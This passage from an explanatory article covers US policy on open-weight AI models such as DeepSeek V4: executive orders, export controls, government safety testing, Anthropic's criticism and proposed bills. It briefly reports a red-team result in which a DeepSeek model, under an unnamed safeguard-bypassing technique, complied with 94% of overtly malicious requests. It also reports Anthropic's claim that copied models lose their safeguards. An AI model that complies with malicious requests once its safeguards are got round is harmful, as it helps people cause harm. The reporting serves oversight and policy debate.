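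That was a reasonable answer to uncertainty, but it depends on someone doing the monitoring. President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, went further than the NTIA by telling agencies to encourage open models, partly because American ones could become the standard for businesses and researchers worldwide. It let developers decide whether to release weights.

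US export controls don't cover open weights either. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights but exempted models with public weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. Such controls could not have stopped V4 anyway, because DeepSeek trained and published it from China.

Officials have instead tested Chinese models. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The tested models were tuned, whereas a base model has no safety training to bypass. The same test would therefore reveal little about V4's base, and a warning on the base is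 unlikely to address concerns about the 94% figure.

Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights private, has been one of DeepSeek's sharpest critics. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2025 that a DeepSeek model was the worst Anthropic had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons. He said he did not think the model was dangerous yet, but that later ones might be. A year later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, far fewer than to the other two. It argued that models copied this way lose their safeguards, and that publishing their weights spreads the abilities beyond any government's control.

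The argument about safeguards is sound, but limited. The evidence is harder to assess, because Amodei did not publish the biological test and Anthropic competes with the companies it criticised. DeepSeek says in the V4 report that it used outside models in one coding comparison only for evaluation, which doesn't answer the accusation about training. The base weights allow a partial check. If V4 behaves like Claude in some way, researchers can see whether it did so before post-training, though they could not tell from this alone where the behaviour came from.

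Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Critics pointed out that it could make downloading a DeepSeek model a crime. In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had together written to Meta about the LLaMA leak, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to submit them to the Department of Energy for evaluation before release. The requirement would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the estimate for V4-Pro. California used the same threshold in a law it passed that month, which requires developers to publish safety information about new models. A model can therefore face the EU's strictest duties while falling well short of the American thresholds.

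Another bill that Hawley introduced that month, with Senator Dick Durbin, is closer to the EU's approach to liability. It would treat AI systems as products, let people sue over harm from defective ones, and bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with the companies that deploy their systems. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. Under those provisions, a warranty disclaimer would protect a company like DeepSeek less, but an injured person would still have to collect any damages from a company in China.
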